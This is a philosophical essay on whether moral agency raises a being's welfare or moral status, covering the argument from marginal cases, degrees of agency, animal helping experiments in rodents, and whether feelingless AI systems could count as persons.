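If only conduct counts, moral agency makes the first person's life better, leaves the second's unchanged, and makes the third's worse. If a kind act adds *a* and a cruel act subtracts *b*, the total is positive only when kind acts make up more than *b* / (*a* + *b*) of all acts. In this example that threshold is three quarters, so an agent who acts kindly more often than cruelly can still have a lower total than the dog.

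One could resist this by saying that virtue adds value but vice subtracts none, just as knowledge may make a life better while ignorance may simply leave out something good. But cruelty isn't just the absence of kindness, since a stone lacks kindness and isn't cruel. Virtue and vice look more like pleasure and pain, where the opposite of the good is bad in itself.

The answer also depends on which theory of welfare we accept. On a hedonist view, cruelty makes the torturer's life worse only if it makes him feel worse, and it may not. But on the same view, the nurse's kindness improves her life only if it makes her feel better, and a selfish colleague who enjoys his evening at home may be just as well off. An objective list theorist can count virtue as good for a person whether or not anyone enjoys it, but has no obvious reason not to count vice as bad for a person too.

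Another reply is that the capacity for morality is valuable however we use it. The last column of the table represents this value with a bonus of 50. With the bonus, even the second person is well ahead of the dog, but the third still isn't, because a fixed bonus can't make up for unlimited wrongdoing. Only a bonus too large for any conduct to cancel would put every moral agent ahead.

The ability to be moral may not make a life better in itself, since a person needs it to be morally bad as well as to be morally good. Kant would say that even a torturer keeps his dignity, but that is a claim about how we may treat him, and he could have dignity while leading a terrible life. A more promising argument for the ability's value is that the torturer could still repent. This gives us a reason to be glad that he has the ability, though the reason seems to depend on the chance that he will use it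 well. If he never does, it is hard to say how it benefited him.

The torturer's ability to be moral seems to make his life morally worse. A shark that bites a swimmer causes harm but does nothing wrong. If the torturer understood moral reasons no better than the shark does, his victims would suffer just as much, but we would have nothing to blame him for.

Several philosophers have recently taken a grim view of how often people act badly, which is partly an empirical matter. David Cooper's *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018) argues that the way humans treat animals supports a harsh moral judgement of humanity. Ian James Kidd's *Philosophical Misanthropy* (2020) also understands misanthropy as a moral condemnation of humanity that doesn't require hating anyone. Toby Svoboda defends a negative judgement of humanity in *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy* (2022).

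If Cooper is right about animals, the wrongs that count toward the total include ordinary habits as well as rare atrocities. A man who is patient with his children and generous to his neighbours may also regularly eat meat from factory farms. Whether this puts his total below zero depends on how much of the blame for the industry belongs to one customer, and on how much he knows about it. We can't settle that for each person from a verdict on humankind. The verdict also leaves out other things that make a life go well, such as friendship and pleasure, so it doesn't show that a typical human has a worse life than a typical dog.

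### Asking a judge who has lived both lives

So far each side has chosen its own examples. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed a procedure for comparing pleasures. One pleasure is more desirable than another if nearly everyone who has experienced both clearly prefers it, apart from any feeling of moral obligation to do so. It is also higher in quality if they would choose it knowing that it brought more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other. Mill thought competent judges would prefer the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral sentiments to those of mere sensation. He also thought few people would agree to become an animal, even if promised all the pleasures that animals enjoy.

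Anderson explains that Mill was answering the charge that utilitarianism reduces morality to our animal nature. Mill replied that it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig. He concedes that the human may be less content, so the frustrations that are a problem for Frey's argument don't refute Mill's.

But a human judge hasn't experienced a pig's pleasures. He has eaten, slept and lain in the sun, but always as a human. A pig finding food by smell may enjoy something he can't imagine. The pig can't judge either, so every judge is human. Singer, in *Practical Ethics*, raises a related doubt about Mill's comparison of Socrates with a fool. Socrates may not know what it is like to enjoy idle pleasures without wanting to understand or improve the world. His education may have taken away his ability to enjoy them in that way.

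A person might also refuse to become a pig for reasons unrelated to pleasure. She would lose her memories, her plans and everyone she loves, and might reasonably think that she would no longer exist. Many people would refuse to become a happier stranger, but their refusal doesn't show that the stranger has a worse life.

Singer's version deals with some of these difficulties. He imagines living as a horse, with only a horse's mind, and then as a human. He then enters a third state in which he is neither but remembers exactly what both lives were like. In that state he chooses which kind of life to have again, assuming that each would be about as good as a life of that kind can reasonably be. He has been a horse, and he isn't defending a life he already has. Singer thinks that he might well prefer the human life, and more generally that we would prefer lives with greater self-awareness and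 a broader range of experience.

The chooser in the third state is biased again, because he has to remember two whole lives and compare them, which humans can do and horses, as far as we know, don't. He may find the horse's life dull because it offers nothing to think about, although the horse never found it dull. If he had a horse's tastes, he might choose grass and company and care nothing for philosophy. If he had no tastes at all, he would have no reason to choose either life.

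A chooser may also remember one life less accurately than the other. Part of a horse's contentment may be that it doesn't compare the present with anything else. A chooser who compares an afternoon in the field with an evening at the theatre may therefore not remember the afternoon as the horse experienced it.

Singer assumes that both lives are reasonably good. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because it rules out comparing a happy human with a neglected horse. But it also excludes many of the lives that cast doubt on the value of autonomy, such as the failed pianist's. If the chooser had to choose between a random human life and a random horse life, he would need to consider how often human lives go badly.

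The chooser would also need to decide how much it matters to act well. Suppose one of the human lives on offer is that of a torturer who enjoys his work and never regrets it. If the chooser considers only what each life was like to live, he may prefer the torturer's life to a good life as a horse. If he refuses it because of what the torturer does to other people, he is relying on a moral standard that he couldn't have learned from being the horse.

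## Humans who are not moral agents, and agents who differ in degree

A newborn baby can't act for moral reasons. Neither can an adult in the last stage of dementia, or some people born with very severe cognitive disabilities. This makes trouble for anyone who thinks that humans outrank animals because humans are moral agents, since many people would like to accept all of these claims:

1. Only moral agents have higher moral status than animals.
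2. Some humans are not moral agents.
3. All humans have higher moral status than any animal.

If only moral agents outrank animals and a baby isn't a moral agent, then the baby doesn't outrank a dog. Anyone who thinks the baby does must reject one of those two premises. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases, or the argument from species overlap, and Peter Singer and Tom Regan both used versions of it to argue for better treatment of animals. The idea is much older. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, quotes Jeremy Bentham's remark that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby.

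The contradiction depends on the claim that only moral agency can raise a being above animals. If other qualities can do so too, the baby may have one of them. Most replies to the argument look for such a quality, which all humans must have and animals must lack. There must also be a reason why it matters as much as agency does.

Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has a severe cognitive disability, objects that colleagues who compare people like her daughter with dogs and pigs often know very little about such people. But the argument works without that comparison, because it requires only one human who isn't a moral agent, such as a healthy newborn. Someone might also doubt that we can compare intelligence across species. Arneson replies that we could then call human minds different from animal minds but not superior, so the case for higher human status would still fail.

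### The kind we belong to

Carl Cohen, who defended experiments on animals, thought it was a mistake to test humans for moral capacity one at a time. He held that a human who can't make moral judgements still has rights because they belong to a kind of being that can. Tibor Machan made a similar point by comparing such humans to a broken chair, which he said is no good to sit on but is still a chair and not a monkey.

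We don't sit on a broken chair, even if it still counts as a chair, because it won't hold us. Similarly, if we respect humans because they are moral agents, it isn't clear why belonging to the same kind as moral agents should be enough. James Rachels imagined the opposite case, a chimpanzee that had somehow learned to read and write. It would be odd to refuse it a place at a university because reading isn't normal for chimpanzees. If we judge the chimpanzee by its own abilities, we need some reason not to judge humans in the same way.

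Cohen could say that a being's kind can raise its status but never lower it, but he would still have to say which kind counts. A baby is a human, a primate and a mammal, and most mammals aren't moral agents. If he chooses "human" because adult humans are moral agents, he is basing the baby's status on what other people can do.

### Potential

Most babies will become moral agents, and no ordinary puppy will. But we don't usually treat people as though they already had the abilities they are going to acquire. For example, we don't let a medical student operate on patients today because she will be an excellent surgeon in ten years.

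An appeal to potential also leaves out the hardest cases. A woman with advanced dementia has lost her potential for moral agency, and some people with severe disabilities never had any. The same appeal may apply to some animals. In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan imagines giving a dog a gene sequence that makes new brain tissue grow. The dog's mental abilities improve every month until, after several years, it is a person. If this were possible, every dog would have some potential to become a person.

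We might reply that the enhanced animal would be a new individual that had replaced the dog. DeGrazia rejects this in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status* (2016) because, by the same reasoning, none of us was ever a newborn. A better reply is that the baby's potential is intrinsic, whereas the dog's is extrinsic because it depends on a great deal of outside help. McMahan has suggested this distinction himself, but he thinks it is only a matter of degree. A baby also needs years of feeding, protection and conversation before it can act on moral reasons.

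### The genetic basis for moral agency

In 2010 S. Matthew Liao proposed that having the genetic basis for moral agency, which nearly every human has at birth, is enough for a being to have rights. The genes that make moral agency possible must be active in the being and work together properly. The being doesn't have to be a moral agent, be capable of becoming one, or belong to a species whose normal members are agents. Liao isn't favouring our species as such, since a member of any species with the right genes would qualify, as would a machine with some physical equivalent of them. Grau (2010) sets out and attacks this proposal in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*.

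Liao's account can include many people with severe cognitive disabilities, because it distinguishes damage to the genetic basis for moral agency from damage that stops that basis from having its normal effect. In some disorders, a mutation in one gene lets amino acids build up until they harm the brain. Babies who start a special diet early enough can often develop normally. Liao infers that children with these disorders have the genetic basis even when nobody treats them in time. Grau replies that this may be true of only some single-gene disorders, since nobody knows which genes moral agency requires.

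Grau's main objection is that so much shouldn't depend on this distinction. He asks us to imagine a couple whose daughter Betsy is conscious but, after exposure to radiation, will never be intelligent enough to be a moral agent. Doctors tell them that the damage lies outside the genetic basis for agency, so on Liao's account Betsy has rights. Months later the doctors discover that they mixed up her results with another child's, and that Betsy lacks one of the relevant genes. On that account she may have no rights, although she is no different from the other child in what she can feel, think or ever learn to do.

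Liao could answer that the genes are sufficient but not necessary for having rights, so Betsy might have rights for some other reason. But that reason would probably apply to the other child as well, and then the genes would not be needed to explain either child's rights.

Grau also thinks that the account gives rights to things that shouldn't have them. Liao says that a cabbage injected with the genes might have rights, and might no longer be a cabbage, if the genes became properly integrated. Grau then supposes that the plant is damaged in a way that permanently prevents it from feeling or thinking. It would still have the genetic basis, just as a baby born without most of its brain may. Liao holds that if we can save either a human or a turtle from traffic, we should save the human, because only the human has rights. By the same reasoning, Grau says, we should save the cabbage before a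 great ape, and a lawnmower with the right hardware, damaged in the same way, before Betsy.

The example of the ape and the cabbage helps to show where the account goes wrong. We value the genes because they normally produce moral agents, so it is hard to see why we should value them where they can't. Even an actual capacity may not be enough if its owner can never use it. Arneson imagines a mouse that has human powers of reasoning in one half of its brain but an unbreakable disposition to behave like any other mouse, and he doubts that these unused powers would give it the status of a human.

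Liao (2012) replied in *The Genetic Account of Moral Status* that Grau's objections don't undermine his view. But he can't answer this objection by pointing to the value of moral agency, because his account was meant to cover humans who will never be moral agents.

### Beings who could have been persons

Shelly Kagan's repair depends on what a being might have been. In *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016), he argues that most of us aren't really speciesists. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, reports his example of Superman, whom nobody values less for belonging to another species. We seem to care about persons, by which Kagan means beings that are self-conscious and at least minimally rational. Being a person in this sense isn't quite the same as being a moral agent, but the argument takes the same form for both.

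A man whose brain was starved of oxygen at birth may never be a person, but he could have been one. Kagan calls such a human a modal person, and he suggests that this fact raises the man's status above that of an animal with similar mental abilities. He calls the view modal personism and says he isn't confident that anyone can adequately defend it.

It is hard to see why something that didn't happen should affect what we owe someone now. Kagan points out that we regret losing a good more when we nearly had it. DeGrazia agrees, but compares this to a football kicker missing an easy field goal. His team may be more upset than if the kick had been hopeless, but it doesn't get points just because he could have scored. Similarly, we may be very sorry that the man never became a person without thinking that he has a higher status because he could have become one.

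DeGrazia also compares two infants born without cerebral hemispheres. One infant's condition arose in the womb. The other's is genetic, and, let us suppose, that infant could not have existed with different genes. Neither is conscious or ever will be. According to modal personism, the first has higher status than the second, because only the first could have been a person.

McMahan thinks Kagan's view may cover far fewer people than Kagan intends. He argues that each of us is essentially a being with the capacity for consciousness. If he is right, an infant who never has that capacity could not have been a person, because nothing without it could have been identical with one of us. Most people with severe congenital disabilities would also fall outside the view, since they lost the physical basis for personhood before they became conscious.

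This is a controversial view of what we are, but McMahan has an objection that doesn't depend on it. Kagan's official definition of a modal person covers only beings that could have been persons but can't become persons now. A healthy newborn can still become a person, so it isn't a modal person, while an infant born without most of its brain is. It would be absurd to conclude that the infant without most of its brain has the higher status. Kagan could widen the definition to include potential persons and give more status to those closer to being persons. But a late foetus is in one way closer to being a person than an adult with a severe lifelong disability, so the foetus might have the higher status. And if it became possible to enhance dogs, they would be modal persons too.

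Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), adds that the idea is older than Kagan seems to realise. Defenders of natural law ethics have long held that we count for more if typical adults of our species are persons, and critics have written extensively against this view.

### Being raised as a person

Tannenbaum and Jaworska (2014) consider what a baby can already do with help. A baby and a dog may have similar mental abilities, but only the baby can take part in a relationship in which someone is raising it to be a person. A father who answers his daughter's babbling as though she were talking is teaching her to talk, and her babbling is an early, incomplete form of conversation. A dog isn't learning to converse when he answers it the same way. Tannenbaum and Jaworska think the capacity to take part in such activities has the same type of value as the capacities that give adults their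 high status.

This improves on an appeal to potential, because it concerns something that the baby can already do. It is harder to extend to a child whose disability means that she will never be a person in the full sense, since her parents can't reasonably expect to make her one. The answer, as Timmerman and Fischer (2019) explain in *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, is that her parents can still treat full personhood as a standard that guides them towards the next best thing. They have reason to do so because they should help her to flourish, which for her would include being a person. The same isn't true of a dog, which can flourish without being a person.

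The account therefore needs a theory of what it means for a particular being to flourish. Suppose that this depends on what is good for normal members of its species. Timmerman and Fischer imagine Anomaly, a girl born to human parents with a mutation so large that, genetically, she belongs to a new species. She looks human and will always have the mind of a two-year-old, which is normal for her kind. She would then seem to have lower status than a human child with the same abilities and prospects. If we say instead that she counts as human because she looks human, we make status depend on appearance.

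If flourishing depends on the individual's own genetic potential, then a girl whose disability is genetic has a lower status than a girl with the same disability who began with normal genes but developed abnormally. Timmerman and Fischer doubt that a lost potential could matter so much. In another of their examples, a scientist edits the genome of a puppy named Briefly so that he would grow up to be a person, but soon regrets it and reverses the change. Briefly grows into an ordinary dog. It is hard to believe that he has a higher status than other dogs because he once had the potential to become a person.

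Tannenbaum and Jaworska could answer that parents have a duty to raise their own child as a person whatever her genes. But people can acquire strange duties. Timmerman and Fischer suggest that someone might have a moral reason to raise a dog as a person because a deluded but much-loved relative asked for it on her deathbed, and the dog's status surely doesn't depend on the relative's request.

### Counting humanity itself

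Grau thinks these difficulties give us reason to reconsider speciesism. If being human is enough for high status, nobody has to examine Betsy's genes. He doesn't claim that being human is necessary, so an alien or a machine could qualify in some other way. He also uses "human" in its everyday sense rather than its biological one, so the word might include Anomaly.

This gives the verdicts that most people want, but it does little to explain them. Robert Nozick suggested that members of any species may favour their own, much as parents may favour their children. Arneson replies that this at most permits us to favour humans. If a Martian would rather save ten ordinary humans than one Martian with dementia, it would be strange to tell him that morality requires him to save the Martian. Yet we would need such a requirement to explain why every human must give Betsy more weight than an ape.

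Someone who finds none of this convincing can give up the claim that all humans outrank all animals, or the claim that moral agency gives anyone a higher status. A unitarian gives up both, so the baby's pain and the dog's both count fully. This threatens babies less than it may seem to, since they have long futures to lose and parents who love them. But it conflicts with the common belief that we would owe more to an orphaned baby with a short life than to a dog with the same interests.

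### Better and worse agents

The argument from marginal cases concerns people who lack moral agency. Arneson is more troubled by a problem that arises even if everyone is a moral agent. Some people understand moral questions far better than others, and some find it much easier to do what they think is right. If having more of this ability puts a human above a dog, it should also put some humans above others.

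Some defenders of hierarchy accept that status varies with agency. According to Sebo's (2019) review of *How to Count Animals*, Kagan thinks a greater capacity for agency gives a being a higher status, and he weights its welfare by that status. Most people who base human worth on moral agency want to avoid ranking humans. They can agree that a thief has forfeited, by what he did, rights that an honest woman still has, but they deny that the two started out with unequal worth.

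John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), tried to explain how people who differ in ability can have equal status. He thought that principles of justice protect beings with two capacities, one for forming a conception of the good and one for a sense of justice. People have these capacities to different degrees, but Rawls said that having them to the minimum degree is a range property, like being inside a circle. A point at the centre and a point near the edge are both inside the circle, and neither is more inside than the other. Similarly, a judge with a fine sense of justice and a man with a rather dull one both have the minimum, so Rawls gives them equal status.

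Points can't be more or less inside a circle, but the point at 0.9 is only 0.2 from the one outside and 0.9 from the one at the centre. We need a reason to group it with the centre, and Arneson finds no plausible one in Rawls. He raises the same worry about the Kantian view that the capacity for rational agency gives all persons equal status. He compares that view to a society that thinks tall people are better than short ones and makes everyone over six feet tall a first-class citizen. These citizens are all equally over six feet, but if height matters, someone who is seven feet tall should rank above someone who is six foot one, and if it doesn't, there was no reason to draw a line at six feet.

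The line between persons and non-persons could be blurred, so that beings well below it aren't persons, beings well above it are, and those in between have no definite status. Arneson thinks this helps with a being that falls just short, because it no longer misses out on a person's status entirely over a tiny difference. But someone still has to decide where the blurred region goes, and beings above it differ as much as before. Arneson imagines a person who claims that the gap between a saintly genius and the least reflective villain matters as much as the gap between that villain and a being that just fails to be a person, and he can't find the mistake in this claim.

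Perhaps some capacity doesn't come in degrees. Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons are beings who want to be moved by some of their desires rather than others, as when an addict wants to act on his desire to quit rather than his craving. A being either has a wish of this kind or doesn't. But Arneson thinks the difference between having such a wish and lacking it could be trivial. He imagines deer that, when in heat, briefly feel revulsion at their usual desire to graze. They would otherwise be like other deer, and nobody would call them persons.

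A Kantian might choose the bare ability to set oneself an end as what matters, since someone who can set only modest ends still sets them. Arneson replies with a creature that sets itself an end only three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the end is to eat lunch. The creature has the ability, but it isn't the kind of agent we had in mind. The ability to choose sensibly among complicated alternatives seems to be what matters, and people plainly differ in that. They also differ in how well they can resist temptation, and Arneson expects that they differ even in how hard they can try.

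### Declining to look inside

Ian Carter replies to half of Arneson's challenge. He thinks respecting people requires us to treat them as opaque, paying attention to what they do as agents without measuring their underlying abilities. For example, a polling official checks that a woman is an adult citizen and hands her a ballot without asking how well she reasons about politics. She would have cause to be insulted if he gave her half a vote because she reasons badly. Bennett, in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, explains that Carter calls this "evaluative abstinence", and uses the idea to argue that the state should not force neurological treatments on offenders.

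Opacity gives us a reason to ignore differences above the threshold, and the six-foot society has no such reason. In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) accepts that people have the underlying abilities to different degrees. He argues that we can have moral reasons to attend only to the range property, and that a society constructs a person's status and ought to do so on that basis.

Critics have worried that this would forbid too much, since we judge one another's abilities all the time. A hospital, for example, has to find out whether an applicant has the judgement to be a surgeon. Carter (2019) answers in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* by distinguishing two versions of his view. In one, only the state has to treat people as opaque. In the other, individuals must treat one another's basic capacities as agents as opaque, and the state must also treat some capacities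 that aren't basic this way. The second version would probably let the hospital ask how well the applicant makes decisions under pressure, but not whether she is enough of an agent to deserve respect.

Someone still has to decide who is above the minimum, though, which requires examining their capacities. Carter's view therefore gives no extra protection to Betsy or a man with advanced dementia. It also leaves open why agents deserve opacity. If they deserve it because agency is especially valuable, Arneson can ask again why more agency doesn't deserve more respect. If the reason is that people find it humiliating to be assessed by others, that is a good reason, but it concerns how to treat people who would mind and doesn't show that a person's toothache matters more than a dog's.

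Arneson also considers a practical defence of equality. Judging people's moral abilities is difficult, and the judges are often prejudiced, so it may be safer for governments to treat all citizens alike. Most supporters of equality want more than this, because they think a clumsy reasoner's freedom matters as much as a philosopher's even when nobody doubts which of them reasons better. Arneson ends by counting it as an advantage of utilitarianism that it doesn't need a line between persons and other beings.

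### Beings with greater moral capacities than ours

So far humans have been at the top of the scale of moral capacity. Suppose drugs, genetic changes or computers one day produced beings who understood moral questions far better than we do and always acted on what they understood. On that scale, a dog might score 1, a typical human 20 and one of these beings 400. If the human outranks the dog because 20 is so much more than 1, the new being seems to outrank the human for the same reason.

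Allen Buchanan resisted this conclusion in a 2009 article on moral status and human enhancement. He treated personhood as a threshold, so that all beings who can respond to reasons and answer for what they do have the full status of persons, and being better at these things does not raise that status. He also found it hard to say what a higher threshold would be like. Jeff McMahan, writing on cognitive enhancement the same year, took the possibility of a higher status more seriously.

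Buchanan's threshold would put the human and the new being on one side and the dog on the other. But the new beings could propose a threshold at 200. We would reply that the step from 1 to 20 is a difference in kind, because a dog can't make a promise at all, whereas the new beings only keep their promises better than we do. That reply is reasonable if they have only more of what we have. But they might also have a moral ability we lack altogether, such as feeling a stranger's interests as vividly as their own. We may be unable to say what that ability is, just as a dog can't tell what it is missing when its owner keeps a promise.

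We could also appeal to what we share with agents whose moral capacity differs from ours in degree. We and they could ask each other to justify our actions, which no dog can do. This would give contractualists a reason to treat us as equals, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks status depends on how much moral capacity a being has.

If these beings did have a higher status, it might become permissible to harm us for their sake, much as many people now think it permissible to kill animals in medical research to save humans. Buchanan doubted that their arrival would reduce our protection. Thomas Douglas argued in 2013 that Buchanan's replies to this worry fail. His own reply was that ordinary humans might become less immune to permissible harm, but the new beings would be highly immune, so the overall distribution of protection need not be worse. Ordinary humans may not find this reassuring,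 but a defender of hierarchy who accepts the present arrangement between humans and animals can't easily object to it.

A unitarian wouldn't give the new beings' headaches any more weight than ours. The beings might still have more to lose by dying, but that doesn't follow from their being more moral. *Bernstein on Moral Status and the Comparative Value of Lives* (Engel 2017) describes an imaginary lost tribe called *Homo moralis*, whose members are wholly compassionate, harm no sentient being and spend their lives helping others. They have no desires about the future, so Engel says death harms them less than it harms us. He still finds it obvious that their lives are more valuable than ours.

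Devoted helpers who never want anything to happen tomorrow are a little hard to imagine, since they couldn't plan a rescue or mean to keep a promise. If we set that aside, the example separates how much someone has to lose from how moral they are, which usually go together when we compare ourselves with dogs. If one of us and one of the islanders were in the sinking boat, a unitarian who looks only at what each will lose should save the human. Someone who would save a human over a dog because the human is more moral has the same reason to save the islander.

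## Whether only humans are moral agents

Moral agency has several components, and a being could have one without the others. Some animals and computer programs may already have part of what makes humans moral agents.

| Component | What it would be in the girl | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | It bothers her that her brother is unhappy | His crying is a noise she wants to stop |
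| Sensitivity to norms | She treats taking other people's things as something one doesn't do | She has learned that taking them gets her shouted at |
| Acting for a moral reason | She gives the car back because it is his | She gives it back to get a biscuit |
| Reflecting on that reason | She can ask whether she should still give it back if he had broken hers | She repeats what her mother says |
| Answerability | She can understand a complaint, explain herself and apologise | She looks sheepish when someone raises their voice |

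We can ask the girl why she gave the car back, though she may not know or may not tell us the truth. We can't ask a rat, so experimenters change the situation until different motives would lead the rat to do different things. Language models, which are programs that respond to text with text, produce good moral reasons whenever anyone asks, but it is hard to know whether those reasons influence what the models do.

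### Animals that help each other

In an experiment published in 1964, Jules Masserman and his colleagues taught rhesus monkeys to pull chains for food, then arranged for one chain to also give another monkey an electric shock. Most of the monkeys would go hungry rather than get food by shocking the other monkey. They may have acted out of concern, or they may have found the sight of a monkey in pain unpleasant without caring about the other monkey. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by giving the monkey a shutter to block its view. If it only wanted to avoid the sight, it could close the shutter and eat.

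Experimenters have tested more of the rival explanations in rats. They typically shut one rat in a narrow tube, called a restrainer, with a door that a free rat can open from outside. According to *Helping-Like Behaviour in Mice Towards Conspecifics Constrained Inside Tubes*, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats released their trapped cagemates, and suggested that the rats acted out of empathy.

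But the free rat might just like opening doors. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) taught rats to open the restrainer before putting another rat in it, and also recorded how quickly they opened it when it was empty or held food. The rats opened it sooner and more often for a cagemate than when it was empty, so they weren't doing it only because they liked opening doors. They may still have wanted company. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour in ants, describes an experiment that tried to rule this out. A rat in a dry chamber could pull a chain to release another rat from a pool of water. The released rat escaped into a third chamber, so the two never met, but the rats in the dry chamber still pulled the chain.

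The same review reports that rats that had released their cagemates went on opening the restrainer just as often and as quickly when it was empty, which is harder to reconcile with empathy. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* also found that rats kept opening an empty box and generally got better at it with practice. Empathy may still have prompted the first openings, since a habit can outlast the motive that started it. But if a rat will open an empty box, the fact that it opens an occupied one doesn't tell us much about its motives.

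The trapped animal may not even be distressed. In *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024) shut hamsters in a tube for 15 minutes at a time. Afterwards the hamsters spent more time near the tube than chance would predict and kept going back into it. Rats may dislike tubes more than hamsters do, but if a trapped rat isn't distressed, a cagemate that frees it isn't relieving distress. In *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest*, mice gnawed through a paper lid to release a cagemate and got faster over ten daily tests. The researchers attributed this to the mice's interest in the tube.

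In early 2025 three research teams reported what mice do when they find another mouse unconscious. In *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) put mice in a cage with an anaesthetised companion. The mice sniffed it, groomed it and licked its eyes, but most of all they gripped its tongue in their teeth and pulled. The ten anaesthetised mice with a companion got back on their feet sooner than the nine left alone. When the researchers pinched anaesthetised mice, pinching the tongue shortened recovery, but pinching a hind paw or the back didn't. This is good evidence that pulling the tongue speeds recovery, but it doesn't show that the mice intend to help.

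*Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes similar behaviour. ScienceAlert reports that the mice pulled their companion's tongue out of its mouth in half the cases. According to Scientific American's *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation*, when the researchers put an object in an unconscious mouse's mouth, the other mouse usually removed it.

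Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, offers a simpler explanation. In this experiment, the unconscious and dead mice lay on their backs, while the mice meant to be asleep lay on their bellies. The other mice tended the unconscious and the dead, and mostly ignored the sleepers. Since mice rarely lie on their backs, that posture and the open mouth may have been enough to trigger ordinary grooming and the removal of debris. Arakawa adds that if we call this a rescue, we should be ready to call it murder when mice eat one another.

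Posture may not explain everything, because Cao and colleagues saw this behaviour only towards living mice. A better test would be to give every unconscious mouse the same drug and lay half of them on their backs and half on their bellies. If the conscious mice tended only those on their backs, Arakawa would probably be right.

The researchers are cautious about attributing intention to the mice. Huizhong Tao, who worked on the study with Sun, told Scientific American that the behaviour might come from an innate impulse that evolved because it helps animals survive. The neurobiologist Peggy Mason thinks the mice are disturbed and curious rather than attempting a rescue. But an innate impulse can still be a form of concern, since a father's urge to pick up his crying baby may also be innate. Rodents may care about one another, but these experiments weren't designed to show whether a mouse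 can reflect on its actions or answer for them.

### Caring without being responsible

If mice care about their companions, Mark Rowlands would say they may be acting for moral reasons. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), he distinguished a moral subject, which is sometimes motivated by moral reasons, from a moral agent, which is also responsible for what it does. He argued that some animals can be moral subjects without being moral agents. Suppose a dog lies down beside a weeping child because she is unhappy. Her unhappiness is a reason to comfort her, and the dog acts on it even though it doesn't know what a moral reason is. But we wouldn't blame the dog if it walked past. Most of us think the same way about a three-year-old who shares her biscuit with a hungry friend.

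Wilcox (2017) argues in *The Agency Account of Moral Status* that any sentient animal can act on its beliefs and desires without examining them. He thinks philosophers have wrongly modelled all agents on humans who deliberate. He concludes that humans and sentient animals have equal moral status, whereas other philosophers use agency to rank humans above animals. His argument doesn't establish that animals act for moral reasons, however. A cat stalking a bird acts for a reason in his sense, but not a moral one. Rowlands also needs evidence that some animals act for the sake of others, and the experiments with rats and mice leave that uncertain.

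In *Moral agency in other animals* (2006), Paul Shapiro goes further than Rowlands. He argues that moral agency doesn't require mastery of moral principles, so many animals are moral agents to some degree and have limited moral obligations. He is surely right about principles, since a kind man who has never formulated one is still a moral agent. It is less clear what it would mean for an animal to have an obligation. A puppy that bites too hard in play may learn to bite more gently when the other puppy stops playing. We could say that it has learned a rule and that the other puppy held it to the rule, but perhaps it has only learned that hard bites end the game. Rowlands avoids this difficulty because he doesn't claim that animals are responsible for what they do.

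Kantians reply that moral action requires reflection. Korsgaard, for example, thinks that a moral agent can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a good reason to act. A mouse that pulls its companion's tongue presumably doesn't ask this. It follows its impulse, and it would follow a harmful one just as readily.

Rowlands answered that reflection doesn't give us the control we imagine. If an impulse can control an animal, a thought about the impulse could control a person in the same way, and a further thought about that thought would raise the same problem. We also give full credit to a woman who jumps into a canal to save a drowning child without stopping to think. A Kantian could reply that she would have approved of her impulse if she had thought about it.

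Reflection matters more when an impulse is mistaken. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* reports that rats release a trapped stranger only if they have lived with a rat of the stranger's strain, even if the stranger is of their own strain. Humans also prefer to help people of a familiar kind. But a man can notice this preference and ask whether a stranger's unfamiliar accent is a reason to leave him trapped in a lift. As far as we know, rats can't do anything similar. We can therefore reasonably demand more of the man than of the rat, and blame him if he walks away. The rat's concern for its cagemate, if it has any, may still be moral.

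### Persons without feelings

The evidence about animals is strongest for concern and weakest for reflection, and the reverse may be true of artificial systems. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a machine could have the moral status of a human being even if it felt nothing. They have in mind language models combined with software that gives them memory, tools and the means to carry out long tasks.

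Their argument begins with the two capacities that Rawls thought principles of justice protect, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Rawls called them the two moral powers. In *Political Liberalism* he wrote that having both is necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society in questions of justice. He wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share even if they disagreed about God, the soul and the nature of the mind. The argument runs roughly as follows:

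1. Any being with both moral powers is a person.
2. A being could have a sense of justice without feeling anything.
3. A being could have a conception of the good without feeling anything.
4. Therefore a being that feels nothing could be a person.

For Rawls, having a sense of justice means understanding fair terms of cooperation, applying them to cases, and acting from them rather than merely in accordance with them. We could test a machine's understanding much as we test a student's. It is harder to tell whether the machine acts from the principles, because that seems to depend on an inner motive. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar trace this requirement to Rawls's worry about people who comply only while it suits them, such as a party that respects elections only as long as it wins. They argue that society needs a commitment that holds when circumstances change, and that training or other safeguards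 might produce one in a machine even if it has no feelings. Researchers could put the machine in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and see whether it plays fair in both.

A reliable disposition isn't quite the same as acting for a moral reason. A man who hands in a wallet containing £20 because it belongs to someone else has acted for a moral reason, even if he would have kept £20,000. A safe stays shut however much money is at stake, but it has no reasons for staying shut. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can reply that the safe doesn't understand or apply any principles. Their case therefore depends on whether a machine without feelings could really understand principles.

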